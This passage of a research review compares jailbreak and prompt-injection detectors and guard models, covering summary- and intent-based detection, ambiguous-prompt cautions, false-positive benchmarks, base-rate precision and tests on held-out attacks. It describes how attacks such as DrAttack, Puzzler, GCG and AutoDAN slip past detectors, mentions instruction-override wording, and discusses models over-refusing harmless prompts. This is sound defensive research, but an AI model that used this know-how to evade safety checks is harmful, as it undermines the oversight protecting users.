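Plain summaries, written without any instruction to look for harm, stopped more attacks than paraphrases did. Shortening a prompt probably removes some of the framing. It also removes details that users care about, as the last column shows, and some attacks may have failed only because the summary was too vague to answer.

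The lost detail matters less for a detector, which doesn't have to replace the user's prompt. But the results are for old models, and rewriting appears to offer less protection now. When Pratap and colleagues tested semantic smoothing, attack success rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite.

### Quoting harmful words or restating the intent

SelfDefend (2024) provides the best-controlled comparison available between picking out harmful words and restating what the user wants, because Wang, Wu and colleagues trained both detectors from the same base model on the same user messages.

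The table shows the share of attack prompts that each detector missed with GPT-3.5 as the target, whether or not GPT-3.5 would have complied. In the third column, a prompt counts as missed only if both detectors passed it.

| Prompts | Quote the harmful part | State the intent | Both detectors together | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 26% | 30% | 21% | 56% |
| GCG | 8% | 8% | 4% | 41% |
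| PAIR | 14% | 16% | 10% | 43% |
| DrAttack | 78% | 18% | 18% | 97% |
| Puzzler | 7% | 20% | 7% | 93% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 75% | 58% | 47% | 95% |
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Quoting the prompt and stating its intent worked about equally well on the first three attacks, which usually leave the request in plain words. The quoting detector did badly on DrAttack, which leaves little to quote. Stating the intent also worked better on DrAttack prompts made for the other three target models in the main test, although the gap was smaller for Llama-2 (36% against 15%).

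The detectors' ranking reverses on Puzzler, where the quoting detector missed 7% to 12% of prompts across the four target models and the intent detector missed 19% to 24%. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that Puzzler's clues contain offensive material, which the quoting detector can quote. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, but the difference is probably real, because it held in all four runs, which appear to have used the same prompts.

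A detector can apparently flag a Puzzler prompt without identifying its goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how closely the detectors' outputs resembled the original harmful requests, counting only attacks the detectors had caught. The detector that quotes the prompt caught more Puzzler attacks but described their goals less accurately, with its quotations scoring 0.73 against 0.79 for the other detector's stated intents. For DAN prompts, which contain the request itself, the quotations scored slightly higher, at 0.93 against 0.92.

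Both detectors missed more than half of the Bengali requests. They had been trained only on English, and a small model that processes Bengali poorly cannot reliably quote or restate the harmful part of a request.

Using both detectors catches at least as many prompts from each attack as the better detector does alone, but few more on DrAttack and Puzzler. The quoting detector missed every DrAttack prompt that the intent detector missed, and the reverse was true for Puzzler. The combination also flags more ordinary prompts than either detector does alone. This comparison is the closest existing evidence for a design that uses both keywords and a summary, but it doesn't directly test Summary the Savior, where the keywords feed into the summary and aren't used to flag prompts separately.

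Even this comparison is imperfect, because only the intent detector gets worked examples and writes a summary before its verdict. Some of its advantage on DrAttack may come from that extra guidance and reasoning. The large gap between both detectors and Llama Guard is harder to interpret. Wang, Wu and colleagues credit it mainly to their detectors' search for the goal, but the training examples also differed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

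### Matched tokens against random tokens

Chen and colleagues tested a component of SENTINEL, the detector that compares a prompt with the answer as it appears. They replaced its matching step with random scores for each token and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Summary the Savior lacks this kind of test.

One test measured how well each method located the original request inside a jailbreak. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen token from the request gets a higher score than one from the framing, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Matching often came close to 1 for GCG, AutoDAN and GPT-Fuzz (which mutates hand-written templates). Random scoring stayed near 0.5.

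Matching also improved detection. The target model was very likely to refuse the shortened text for most jailbreaks after matching, whereas jailbreaks often passed as harmless after random scoring. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the intent more precisely improves the defence.

But random selection is a weak baseline, and all three attacks wrap a request without rewriting it. A second comparison is more informative because it skips extraction and computes the same harmfulness score on the full text. On Llama-2 7B, the scores of many jailbreaks then overlapped with those of harmless prompts. Extraction raised the jailbreaks' scores and barely changed those of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence that isolating the goal helps, at least when the score comes from the target model's activations.

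Chen and colleagues also compared SENTINEL with Intention Analysis, which has the target model itself state the intention. On Llama-3.1 8B, the attack success rate for GCG was 1.0% with two-step Intention Analysis and 2.3% with SENTINEL. SENTINEL had the lower rate for the other two attacks, with 0.3% for AutoDAN and 0.7% for GPT-Fuzz, compared with 9.3% and 8.7% for Intention Analysis.

The written intention therefore worked well against short suffixes but was weaker against elaborate templates. The comparison favours SENTINEL in one respect, because it can use the beginning of the answer to locate the goal, while a detector that summarises the prompt before the target model starts answering cannot.

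### Goal and framing inside a model

All these tests assume that a detector can separate a prompt's goal from its framing. Farzam and colleagues looked for that separation in language models' activations. They used GPT-4.1 to create prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and others that share a framing but differ in goal. Their 6,269 prompts form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

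They then trained a small network to convert a model's activations into two lists of numbers, v_g for the goal and v_f for the framing. The training objective has three main parts:

L = L_contrastive + λ₁·L_orth + λ₂·L_recon.

The contrastive part makes the v_g lists more similar for prompts with the same goal and less similar for prompts with different goals, and does the same with v_f for framings. L_orth penalises overlap between the two lists. L_recon penalises the network if the original activations can't be reconstructed from the two lists, which stops it from discarding too much. The λs weight the last two parts.

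The separation was only partial, though each list varied more with the property it was meant to capture than with the other. Across four models, differences in goal accounted for 30% to 37% of the variation in v_g, and differences in framing for 12% to 18%. For v_f, differences in framing accounted for 22% to 29% of the variation, and differences in goal for 18% to 20%.

Farzam and colleagues expected some leakage and didn't try to eliminate it. A prompt's framing and goal are never fully independent, because the framing has to suit the goal for the prompt to make sense. This also makes it hard to write a summary that keeps the goal and discards the framing. In a request for a story about drug dealing, for instance, the story is part of what the user wants.

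Farzam and colleagues' detector uses only v_f. It learns the pattern of framings in about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing falls too far outside it. Using the most useful layer of each model, it was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations.

Framing alone is therefore a strong indicator of whether a prompt in this collection is an attack. One reason may be that the jailbreaks were derived from PAIR prompts and the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, so the two groups differ in style as well as in purpose. Goals leaking into v_f may also have helped.

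This makes it harder to interpret the results of any detector meant to look for the goal. Summary the Savior could also score well by recognising typical jailbreak framings. Paired prompts like Farzam and colleagues' could test for this. If the summariser still answered "harmful" when a harmless goal replaced the harmful one in the same framing, it would be responding to the framing.

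## Tests on ambiguous and harmless prompts

A detector that reacts to framings or alarming words will also flag prompts from people who mean no harm. Some harmless prompts contain a word with both an alarming and an innocent sense, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Others deal with a sensitive subject for a legitimate purpose, such as writing a novel about addiction. There are also prompts for information that could be used well or badly, depending on who is asking and why.

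The outputs in this table are made up, but they show what three ways of restating a prompt can do with each case:

| Prompt | Keyword list | Summary | Statement of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a process that keeps restarting?" | kill | The user wants to stop a computer program. | To stop a program |
| "Write a story whose main character uses drugs." | drugs | The user wants fiction about drug use and doesn't ask how to get or make drugs. | To read a story |
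| "How can I get into an account without the password?" | get into an account | The user wants access to an account and doesn't say whose it is. | To recover their own account, or to break into someone else's |

The keyword "kill" is misleading on its own, but the rest of the sentence shows which sense the user means, so a good summary or statement of intent removes the ambiguity.

A summary of the drug story request can record everything relevant, but someone still has to decide whether the service should write the story. The operators of a children's homework app and of a tool for novelists could reasonably decide differently. The statement of intent doesn't mention the drugs, which does no harm here but would if the story had to include a drug recipe.

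Someone who has forgotten a password and someone who wants to read an ex-partner's messages can ask the question about the account in exactly the same words, so a detector that sees only the prompt must treat them alike. Suppose 100 people send this prompt and two of them are malicious. Blocking it turns away 98 honest users, while answering it helps two malicious ones. Blocking is better only if helping a malicious user does more than 49 times as much harm as refusing an honest one.

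In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, in two wordings. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. The blunt wording is weak evidence of bad intent, and an attacker can easily avoid it.

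### Passing ambiguous prompts on with a caution

Rahman and Harris created their ambiguous class for prompts like the drug story. They also use it for a request closer to harm, a story about a fake charity that disguises illegal activity. To test the caution, Rahman and Harris took the PAIR prompts that their detector had labelled ambiguous and compared the attack success rates under three treatments:

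| Treatment of ambiguous PAIR prompts | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on unchanged | 100% | 7% | 76% |
| Pass on with a caution | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Block | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the PAIR prompts made for Llama-2 had received the label, so the Llama-2 column uses prompts made for GPT-3.5.

The caution worked very well on GPT-4 but only partly on Vicuna. Rahman and Harris attribute the difference to Vicuna's lack of safety training. If Llama Guard scored these answers, as it did in the main test, it may have missed some harmful ones, so the true rates may be above the reported zeros. Rahman and Harris also don't report results for adding the caution to every prompt without a detector. If GPT-4 did equally well that way, the detector would add nothing for these prompts.

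The paper also doesn't say how many prompts were ambiguous. The overall success rate of 22% on Vicuna and the 29% rate with a caution imply about 76 out of 100, but as noted earlier, that doesn't fit the paper's other figures.

If the estimate is roughly right, the detector labelled at most a quarter of these attacks harmful, though all had harmful goals. It left the decision on most of them to Vicuna, the model least able to make it.

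The group of ambiguous prompts was smaller for GPT-4. Without a caution, 76% of them succeeded, but only 34 of all 100 attacks did. If the same judge scored both tests, the group contained at most about 45 prompts.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Blocking everything ambiguous stops more attacks than a caution does, so the case for the third class depends on what blocking would cost harmless users. Rahman and Harris measured this on 200 prompts from WildTeaming at Scale, a public collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Most of the 200 were harmless, though some touched on sensitive subjects, and Llama Guard classified 198 as safe. The detector labelled 8% of them ambiguous, or 16 prompts. GPT-4 judged which answers were refusals:

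| Treatment of ambiguous prompts | Refused by Vicuna | Refused by Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on unchanged | 3% | 7% |
| Pass on with a caution | 3% | 7% |
| Block | 9% | 12% |

Blocking 16 of the 200 prompts raised the refusal rate by six points for Vicuna and five for Llama-2, rather than the full eight, so the models must already have been refusing some of the ambiguous prompts that were blocked. The figures imply about four of the 16 for Vicuna and six for Llama-2. Vicuna refused only about two of the other 184 prompts, so it and the detector seem to reject some of the same prompts.

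This result is promising, but the sample is very small. Vicuna answered only about 12 of the ambiguous prompts without the caution, so the caution could cause at most about 12 new refusals. Even if it caused none, the true rate of new refusals could be as high as 22%. The test also counts only outright refusals, so it scores a vague or evasive answer the same as a helpful one.

The 200 prompts came from the evaluation data, but some of the training data came from the same collection, so the detector had probably seen similar prompts. Rahman and Harris also trained it on XSTest and OR-Bench, two standard sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so neither set could serve as an entirely new test.

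### Guard models with a third label

A year earlier, NVIDIA's *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a similar class, "Needs Caution", so that a system wouldn't have to treat an unclear request as unsafe and block it. Twelve annotators labelled conversations between people and a language model, with at least three annotations for each conversation. They agreed only about 74% of the time, and about 13% of the examples were labelled "Needs Caution".

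Ghosh and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama Guard on these data. The defensive version counts "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the permissive one counts it as safe. They compared F1 scores, which are high only if a guard catches most of the harmful examples and most of its flags are correct. On NVIDIA's own test set, the defensive version scored 0.85 and the permissive one 0.76. The order reversed on OpenAI's moderation test set, with 0.68 for the defensive version and 0.77 for the permissive one, because the two test sets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

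In both versions, the guard's final output does not include the third label. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which describes the next dataset, keeps "Needs Caution" as a label for annotators who are unsure, but counts it as safe in every reported experiment.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, does output a third level. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context, or on which different applications may disagree. Such examples were scarce, so the Qwen team found more by making models disagree:

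1. They split the training data in half.
2. On one half, they trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled the other half, and the team marked an example controversial if the labels conflicted.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

An operator can then treat controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the version with 4 billion parameters:

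| Test set | Trained with two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

The choice of mode can gain as many as 10 points over a two-label guard or lose as many as 11. The Qwen team's headline averages use the better mode's score on each test set. To get the same benefit, an operator must know in advance which mode fits the service.

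"Controversial" also differs in meaning from Rahman and Harris's "ambiguous". The "controversial" label marks prompts close to the line between safe and unsafe, wherever an operator draws it. The question about the account could go without that label, because a strict and a lenient model might both treat the user as the account's owner.

Newer guards give operators more precise control over what counts as unsafe. *FlexGuard* (2026) replaces fixed labels with a continuous risk score, so a strict service can act at a lower score than a permissive one. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard that can apply a written policy from the operator. Both approaches help with disagreements about policy, but neither gives the guard information about who is asking.

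### Judging the answer instead of the intent

OpenAI's safe-completions training makes the target model's response depend less on the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues train the model to give as much help as it safely can. The model answers harmless requests in full, gives only general guidance when details would be dangerous, and refuses when it can't safely help at all, ideally suggesting an alternative.

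During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a reward

r = h·s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks a question with both legitimate and harmful uses. A detailed answer that breaks the safety policy might have h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or pointing to a safer option.

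Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had safe-completions training, with o3, which had been trained to either comply or refuse. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher for requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so a controlled test on a smaller model is better evidence of the training's effect. In that test, safe-completions training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on other requests.

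In the controlled test, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, so their ratings are a useful check on the automatic graders.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. Yuan and colleagues tested both models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. They rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

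Rahman and Harris's caution is meant to achieve a similar result with a single added instruction, which may explain why its effect depends so heavily on the target model. Safe-completions training builds the behaviour into the target model, so the model doesn't need a detector to flag ambiguous requests. But the model still has to judge which details are dangerous, and it should still refuse if the user states a harmful purpose. The test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so these results don't show how well the training resists deliberate jailbreaks. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

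### XSTest, OR-Bench and other harmless test sets

Several public test sets measure how often guards flag harmless prompts:

- **XSTest** uses alarming words in innocent contexts, including "kill" for ending a computer process.
- **OR-Bench** is a larger collection of requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily.
- **PHTest** contains harmless prompts with superficially unsafe wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.
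- **NotInject** has three groups of 113 harmless prompts, containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions.

Recent false positive rates come from three groups, each presenting its own detector. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports rates on XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of everyday prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates on PHTest and NotInject. 0DIN, which pays researchers for new jailbreaks and offers a detector called SusFactor, reports a rate on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

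| Harmless prompts | Measured by | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard (strict) | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | *PGuard* | 0.6% | 0.4% | Not reported |
| WildChat (real conversations) | *PGuard* | 5.5% | 13.0% | Not reported |
| XSTest | *PGuard* | 1.1% | 12.9% | Not reported |
| OR-Bench | *PGuard* | 8.6% | 7.7% | Not reported |
| NotInject, three trigger words | Lek and colleagues | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
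| PHTest | Lek and colleagues | 23.0% | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | 0DIN | 45.0% | Not reported | 23.0% |

WildGuard wrongly flags between 0.6% and 45% of harmless prompts, depending on the test. It does very well on XSTest, so it can clearly handle many alarming words in innocent contexts. But it flags 23% of the prompts in PHTest, which are also innocent prompts with alarming wording, so a good XSTest score alone is poor evidence that a guard has stopped relying on such wording. XSTest has also been public since 2023, and some developers, including Rahman and Harris, train on it. WildGuard flags nearly half of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which are harder because each one shares a sensitive subject with a harmful request, rather than just containing an alarming word that context can explain.

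The flag rate on real conversations is the most relevant to a service. Qwen3Guard flagged 13% of the WildChat prompts but only 0.4% of the tidy instructions in Alpaca. Some of these flags may be correct, if harmful messages remained in the sample.

OR-Bench is known to mislabel some prompts. *DDOR* (2026) reports a check of 300 OR-Bench prompts, half from the hard "safe" set and half from the toxic set. Of the prompts found to be harmful, 28% were in the safe set. The published error rates imply that 56 of the 150 prompts from the safe set, or 37%, were harmful. The benchmark would count a guard's correct flags on those 56 prompts as false positives.

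In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) describe the opposite mistake in another test set, WildGuardTest. One prompt there asks about translating a historical novel for a class assignment, and also tells the model to override all previous requests. The test set labels it a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar consider it harmless because its goal is purely academic, even though its framing is typical of an attack. A detector that judges prompts by their goal should classify this one as harmless, which would count as an error on this test set.

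### Do guards react to trigger words?

NotInject gives fairly direct evidence that some guards flag harmless prompts because of trigger words, since the number of trigger words rises while the prompts stay harmless. In the test by Lek and colleagues, IBM's Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word, 6 of those with two and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard's false flags went from 0 to 1 to 4, and WildGuard's from 1 to 1 to 3. Apart from Granite Guardian's, these counts are too small to compare the guards firmly, but most of the guards that made any mistakes made more as the trigger words increased.

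Lek and colleagues also fed guards a prompt a little at a time and recorded how the estimated probability of harm changed. In a request involving credit cards, the probability jumped when the phrase "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the classification. Across all of XSTest, existing guards' estimates often rose from a low probability to near certainty after one short fragment.

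They blame the usual training method, which rewards a guard only for giving the right verdict and so lets it rely on whatever words separate the training examples. Their own detector, LLaDA-Guard, calculates how probable the prompt's words would be if the prompt were harmful and if it were harmless, then chooses the label that makes them more probable. It flagged none of the prompts in NotInject but 12% of those in PHTest, more than twice the share that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

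The Qwen team tried to prevent the problem by training on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones of similar structure, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake. Qwen3Guard's results on XSTest and PHTest suggest this wasn't enough, at least in strict mode. Another approach is to have the guard consider both possible verdicts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that one such guard, ARBITER, flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts without having trained on that set.

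Detectors that rely on wording also miss attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a test of 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the mildest versions, 77% of the middle ones and 94% of the bluntest. The target model answered 340 of the mildest versions and only 12 of the bluntest, so the guard did best on the requests that the model was already most likely to refuse.

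Lowering a guard's threshold would catch more of the mild versions, but would also flag more harmless prompts that resemble them. A summary could help if it stated the request just as plainly however the prompt was worded. Rahman and Harris haven't tested their summariser on rewordings like these.

### Base rates

Take again a service that receives a million prompts, a thousand of them attacks. Suppose its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless prompts:

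| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,000 | 49,950 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. Reviewing every flag by hand at one minute each would take about 848 hours, or 106 eight-hour shifts.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, t the share of attacks the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then

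precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. All the rates in the table of test sets are well above that, although most of those sets are deliberately difficult. Even the 0.4% rate on Alpaca would produce about four false alarms for every attack caught.

0DIN reports the same problem with SusFactor. On JailbreakBench, it catches about 88% of successful attacks and flags 9% of harmless requests. If 1% of prompts were attacks, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. 0DIN recommends that operators set the threshold for their own traffic, block automatically only at high scores and send uncertain cases to human reviewers.

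Test sets often contain far too many attacks, so a guard can score high precision even if it flags many harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a precision of 99.03% for the guard LR-Guard on WildJailbreak. That test has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, and LR-Guard flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and one attack per thousand prompts, its precision would be about 1%.

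The same arithmetic is a reason to attach a caution to ambiguous prompts rather than block them. Suppose Summary the Savior labelled 8% of harmless prompts ambiguous, as Rahman and Harris's figures suggest for their 200 prompts, and 76% of attacks, as their figures suggest for PAIR on Vicuna. Among the million prompts, it would label about 80,000 harmless prompts and 760 attacks ambiguous, or 105 harmless prompts for every attack. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer sensitive prompts than their sample, but even if the detector labelled only 0.8% of harmless prompts ambiguous, blocking every ambiguous prompt would stop about ten harmless prompts for each attack.

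## Tests on attacks kept out of training

Held-out tests show how well a detector handles attacks it didn't train on, whether researchers withhold one attack family, one dataset or everything after a certain date. The number to look at is

drop = detection rate after training with such attacks − detection rate after training without them,

with both rates measured at the same false positive rate. If a detector catches 98% of role-play jailbreaks after training on role-play and 90% after training without it, the drop is 8 points, and the share of attacks it misses has risen from 2% to 10%.

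A small drop in accuracy on attacks withheld from training is evidence that a detector is attack-independent in one sense, that it works on unseen attack families. The evidence is stronger when the withheld attacks differ more from the attacks used in training. Even no drop at all is only weak evidence that the detector would withstand adaptive attackers.

### Withholding one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. When they split the data at random, it caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks in the test portion. They then withheld one type of jailbreak at a time:

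| Withheld type | Share caught | Change from 98.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% | −2 points |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% | +2 points |
| "Sudo" (administrator) mode | 100% | +2 points |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% | −2 points |
| Appeal to ethics | 92% | −6 points |

The drops are small, but three of the five attack types are forms of privilege escalation, so when one of them was held out, the other two stayed in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the high scores on those three types to this similarity. The appeal to ethics had no similar type in the training data and showed the largest drop.

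The types weren't cleanly separated either. Hawkins and colleagues labelled only some of the jailbreaks by hand and used other BERT models, which were just over 80% accurate, to label the rest. Some jailbreaks of the withheld type therefore probably stayed in the training data under another label, which would make the drop look smaller than it is.

The researchers used KeyBERT, which extracts a text's most representative words, to see what sets jailbreaks apart. The most common keywords in jailbreaks were "ChatGPT", "AI" and "OpenAI", and others included "DAN", "character", "ethics" and "guidelines". These words are frequent in the prompts, but the classifier may have relied on others.

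Nearly all of them belong to the framing, whereas the keywords that Rahman and Harris extract are meant to reveal the goal. Some of the jailbreaks in this study are templates with a blank where the harmful request would go, so they contain no goal. The results therefore suggest that a classifier can apply what it learned from some framings to others, but they don't measure how well a detector that looks for the goal would do.

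### Withholding a whole dataset

Detectors' performance drops much more when researchers withhold a whole dataset instead of one type of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. These included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, harmless prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user). He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1 8B, withholding each dataset in turn.

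His main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell from 0.996 with a random split to 0.912 when whole datasets were withheld from training, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

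Results varied widely between datasets of the same kind. When Fomin withheld one dataset at a time from training, the classifier caught 91% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Withholding both lowered accuracy on plain harmful requests from 71% to 45%. Withholding both main jailbreak collections made almost no difference compared with withholding one (71% against 70%), perhaps because the mixed datasets still contained jailbreaks.

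Because new goals can be a problem even in plain requests, a test that withholds only framings from training could miss a large weakness in detectors that look for the goal.

One likely reason for the drops is that a classifier can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognising their source. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole drop, because removing the 14 he identified in a related classifier hardly changed its performance. The best of the seven standard remedies he tried raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

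Rahman and Harris's summariser could learn similar shortcuts, because at least one of its training collections, AdvBench, consists entirely of harmful requests.

Some detectors do pass this kind of test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from withheld families, with no false positives. But all these attacks try to make a model reveal its system prompt, whereas jailbreaks can have almost any harmful goal.

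Detectors can also be confident when they miss unfamiliar attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three public prompt-injection detectors, with each threshold fixed at a level that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. On average, they gave the attacks they missed a probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer wouldn't have caught most of them.

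### Training on one month and testing on the next nine

Attackers drop old tricks and pick up new ones, and withholding one attack family at a time doesn't reproduce that change. Piet and colleagues tried to reproduce it in JailbreaksOverTime. The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are reconstructions of what users might have sent. Piet and colleagues took 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. They assumed that half of users chose templates with many votes and the other half chose templates that were quickly gaining votes. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites and needed a lot of cleaning by hand. Nearly all the jailbreaks were templates without a request, so the researchers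 added a different harmful request to each.

A detector based on Llama-3.2 3B was trained on the first month and left unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month.

Retraining the detector every week raised the overall figure to 99.7%. This worked equally well whether people or the detector itself labelled the new prompts. New jailbreaks were usually similar enough to old ones that the detector still recognised them, and training on these prepared it for the next small change in attacks.

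This only works if the detector starts out good enough to label the new prompts correctly. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Labelled data at the start | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

With one week of labelled data and monthly retraining, the detector's own labels brought almost no improvement (95.6%).

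The decay is real, but its size is uncertain because the 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat use only 76 templates, so a few popular ones can have a large effect on the results. Piet and colleagues also left out jailbreaks written for a single request, multi-turn conversations, and machine-generated attacks, which may change faster than templates that people copy from a website.

Self-labelling can fail badly when attacks change suddenly. Even with retraining, the detector caught only 14% of successful prompts from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN, both machine-generated attacks. It would have labelled most of these prompts harmless, so further retraining on its own labels could easily have made it worse.

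### Finding new jailbreaks by reusing them

To find attacks like these, Piet and colleagues built what they call an active monitor. It needs no training on jailbreaks and relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many different requests:

1. If the target model's answer looks harmful to OpenAI's moderation service, the monitor investigates the prompt.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the harmful request from the exploit and puts a blank in its place.
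3. The monitor fills the blank with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to Mistral-7B.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

The different kinds of harm matter because a model sometimes answers the old request instead of the new one. All ten answers would then be harmful, but in the same way, so the monitor wouldn't count them as ten successes.

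At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. The retrained detector did better on the main dataset, catching 99.8% of all jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. But the monitor did far better on the new attacks, catching 79% of successful GCG prompts and 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts.

GPT-4o-mini separated the request from the exploit correctly 95% of the time, which suggests that a language model can find the goal inside an ordinary jailbreak. It had more trouble with GCG and AutoDAN prompts, parts of which may be nonsense. Piet and colleagues attribute the attacks the monitor missed to this separation step.

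The monitor can't confirm a jailbreak that works for only one request, and it doesn't start until the target model has produced a harmful answer. It's therefore better suited to discovering new attacks, which developers can then add to a faster detector's training data.

### Training without any jailbreaks

The most demanding test withholds every jailbreak family from training. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector only on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on jailbreaks from AutoDAN, from an optimisation method named Adaptive Attack, and from CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code.

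ALERT reads the target model's activations in the fourth layer. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers from its input x and multiplies them together, item by item:

h = h_c ⊙ h_g, where h_c = LIN_c(x) and h_g = σ(LIN_g(x)).

LIN_c and LIN_g are learned linear functions, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Even when a number in one list is large, the product can be close to zero if the number it is multiplied by is close to zero. ALERT therefore takes the two lists before the model multiplies them, applies a separate classifier to each, and averages the classifiers' results.

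It also compares each token's numbers with the averages for harmless and harmful training prompts, and gives less weight to tokens far from both. The aim is to keep the request and ignore the odd text around it.

Averaged over three test sets and three attacks, ALERT was 96.3% accurate on Llama-3 8B, 94.4% on Mistral 7B and 90.0% on Vicuna 7B. The best competing detector scored 75.8%, 55.6% and 79.5%. Several others scored near 50%, no better than guessing, since about half the test prompts were jailbreaks.

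This is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise harmful requests without seeing any jailbreaks and then find them inside jailbreaks. However, one of the three test attacks, AutoDAN, wasn't completely unseen, because Lin and colleagues compared activations for harmless, harmful and AutoDAN prompts when they chose the layer. This can't fully explain the results, because ALERT did at least as well on the other two attacks in nearly every test.

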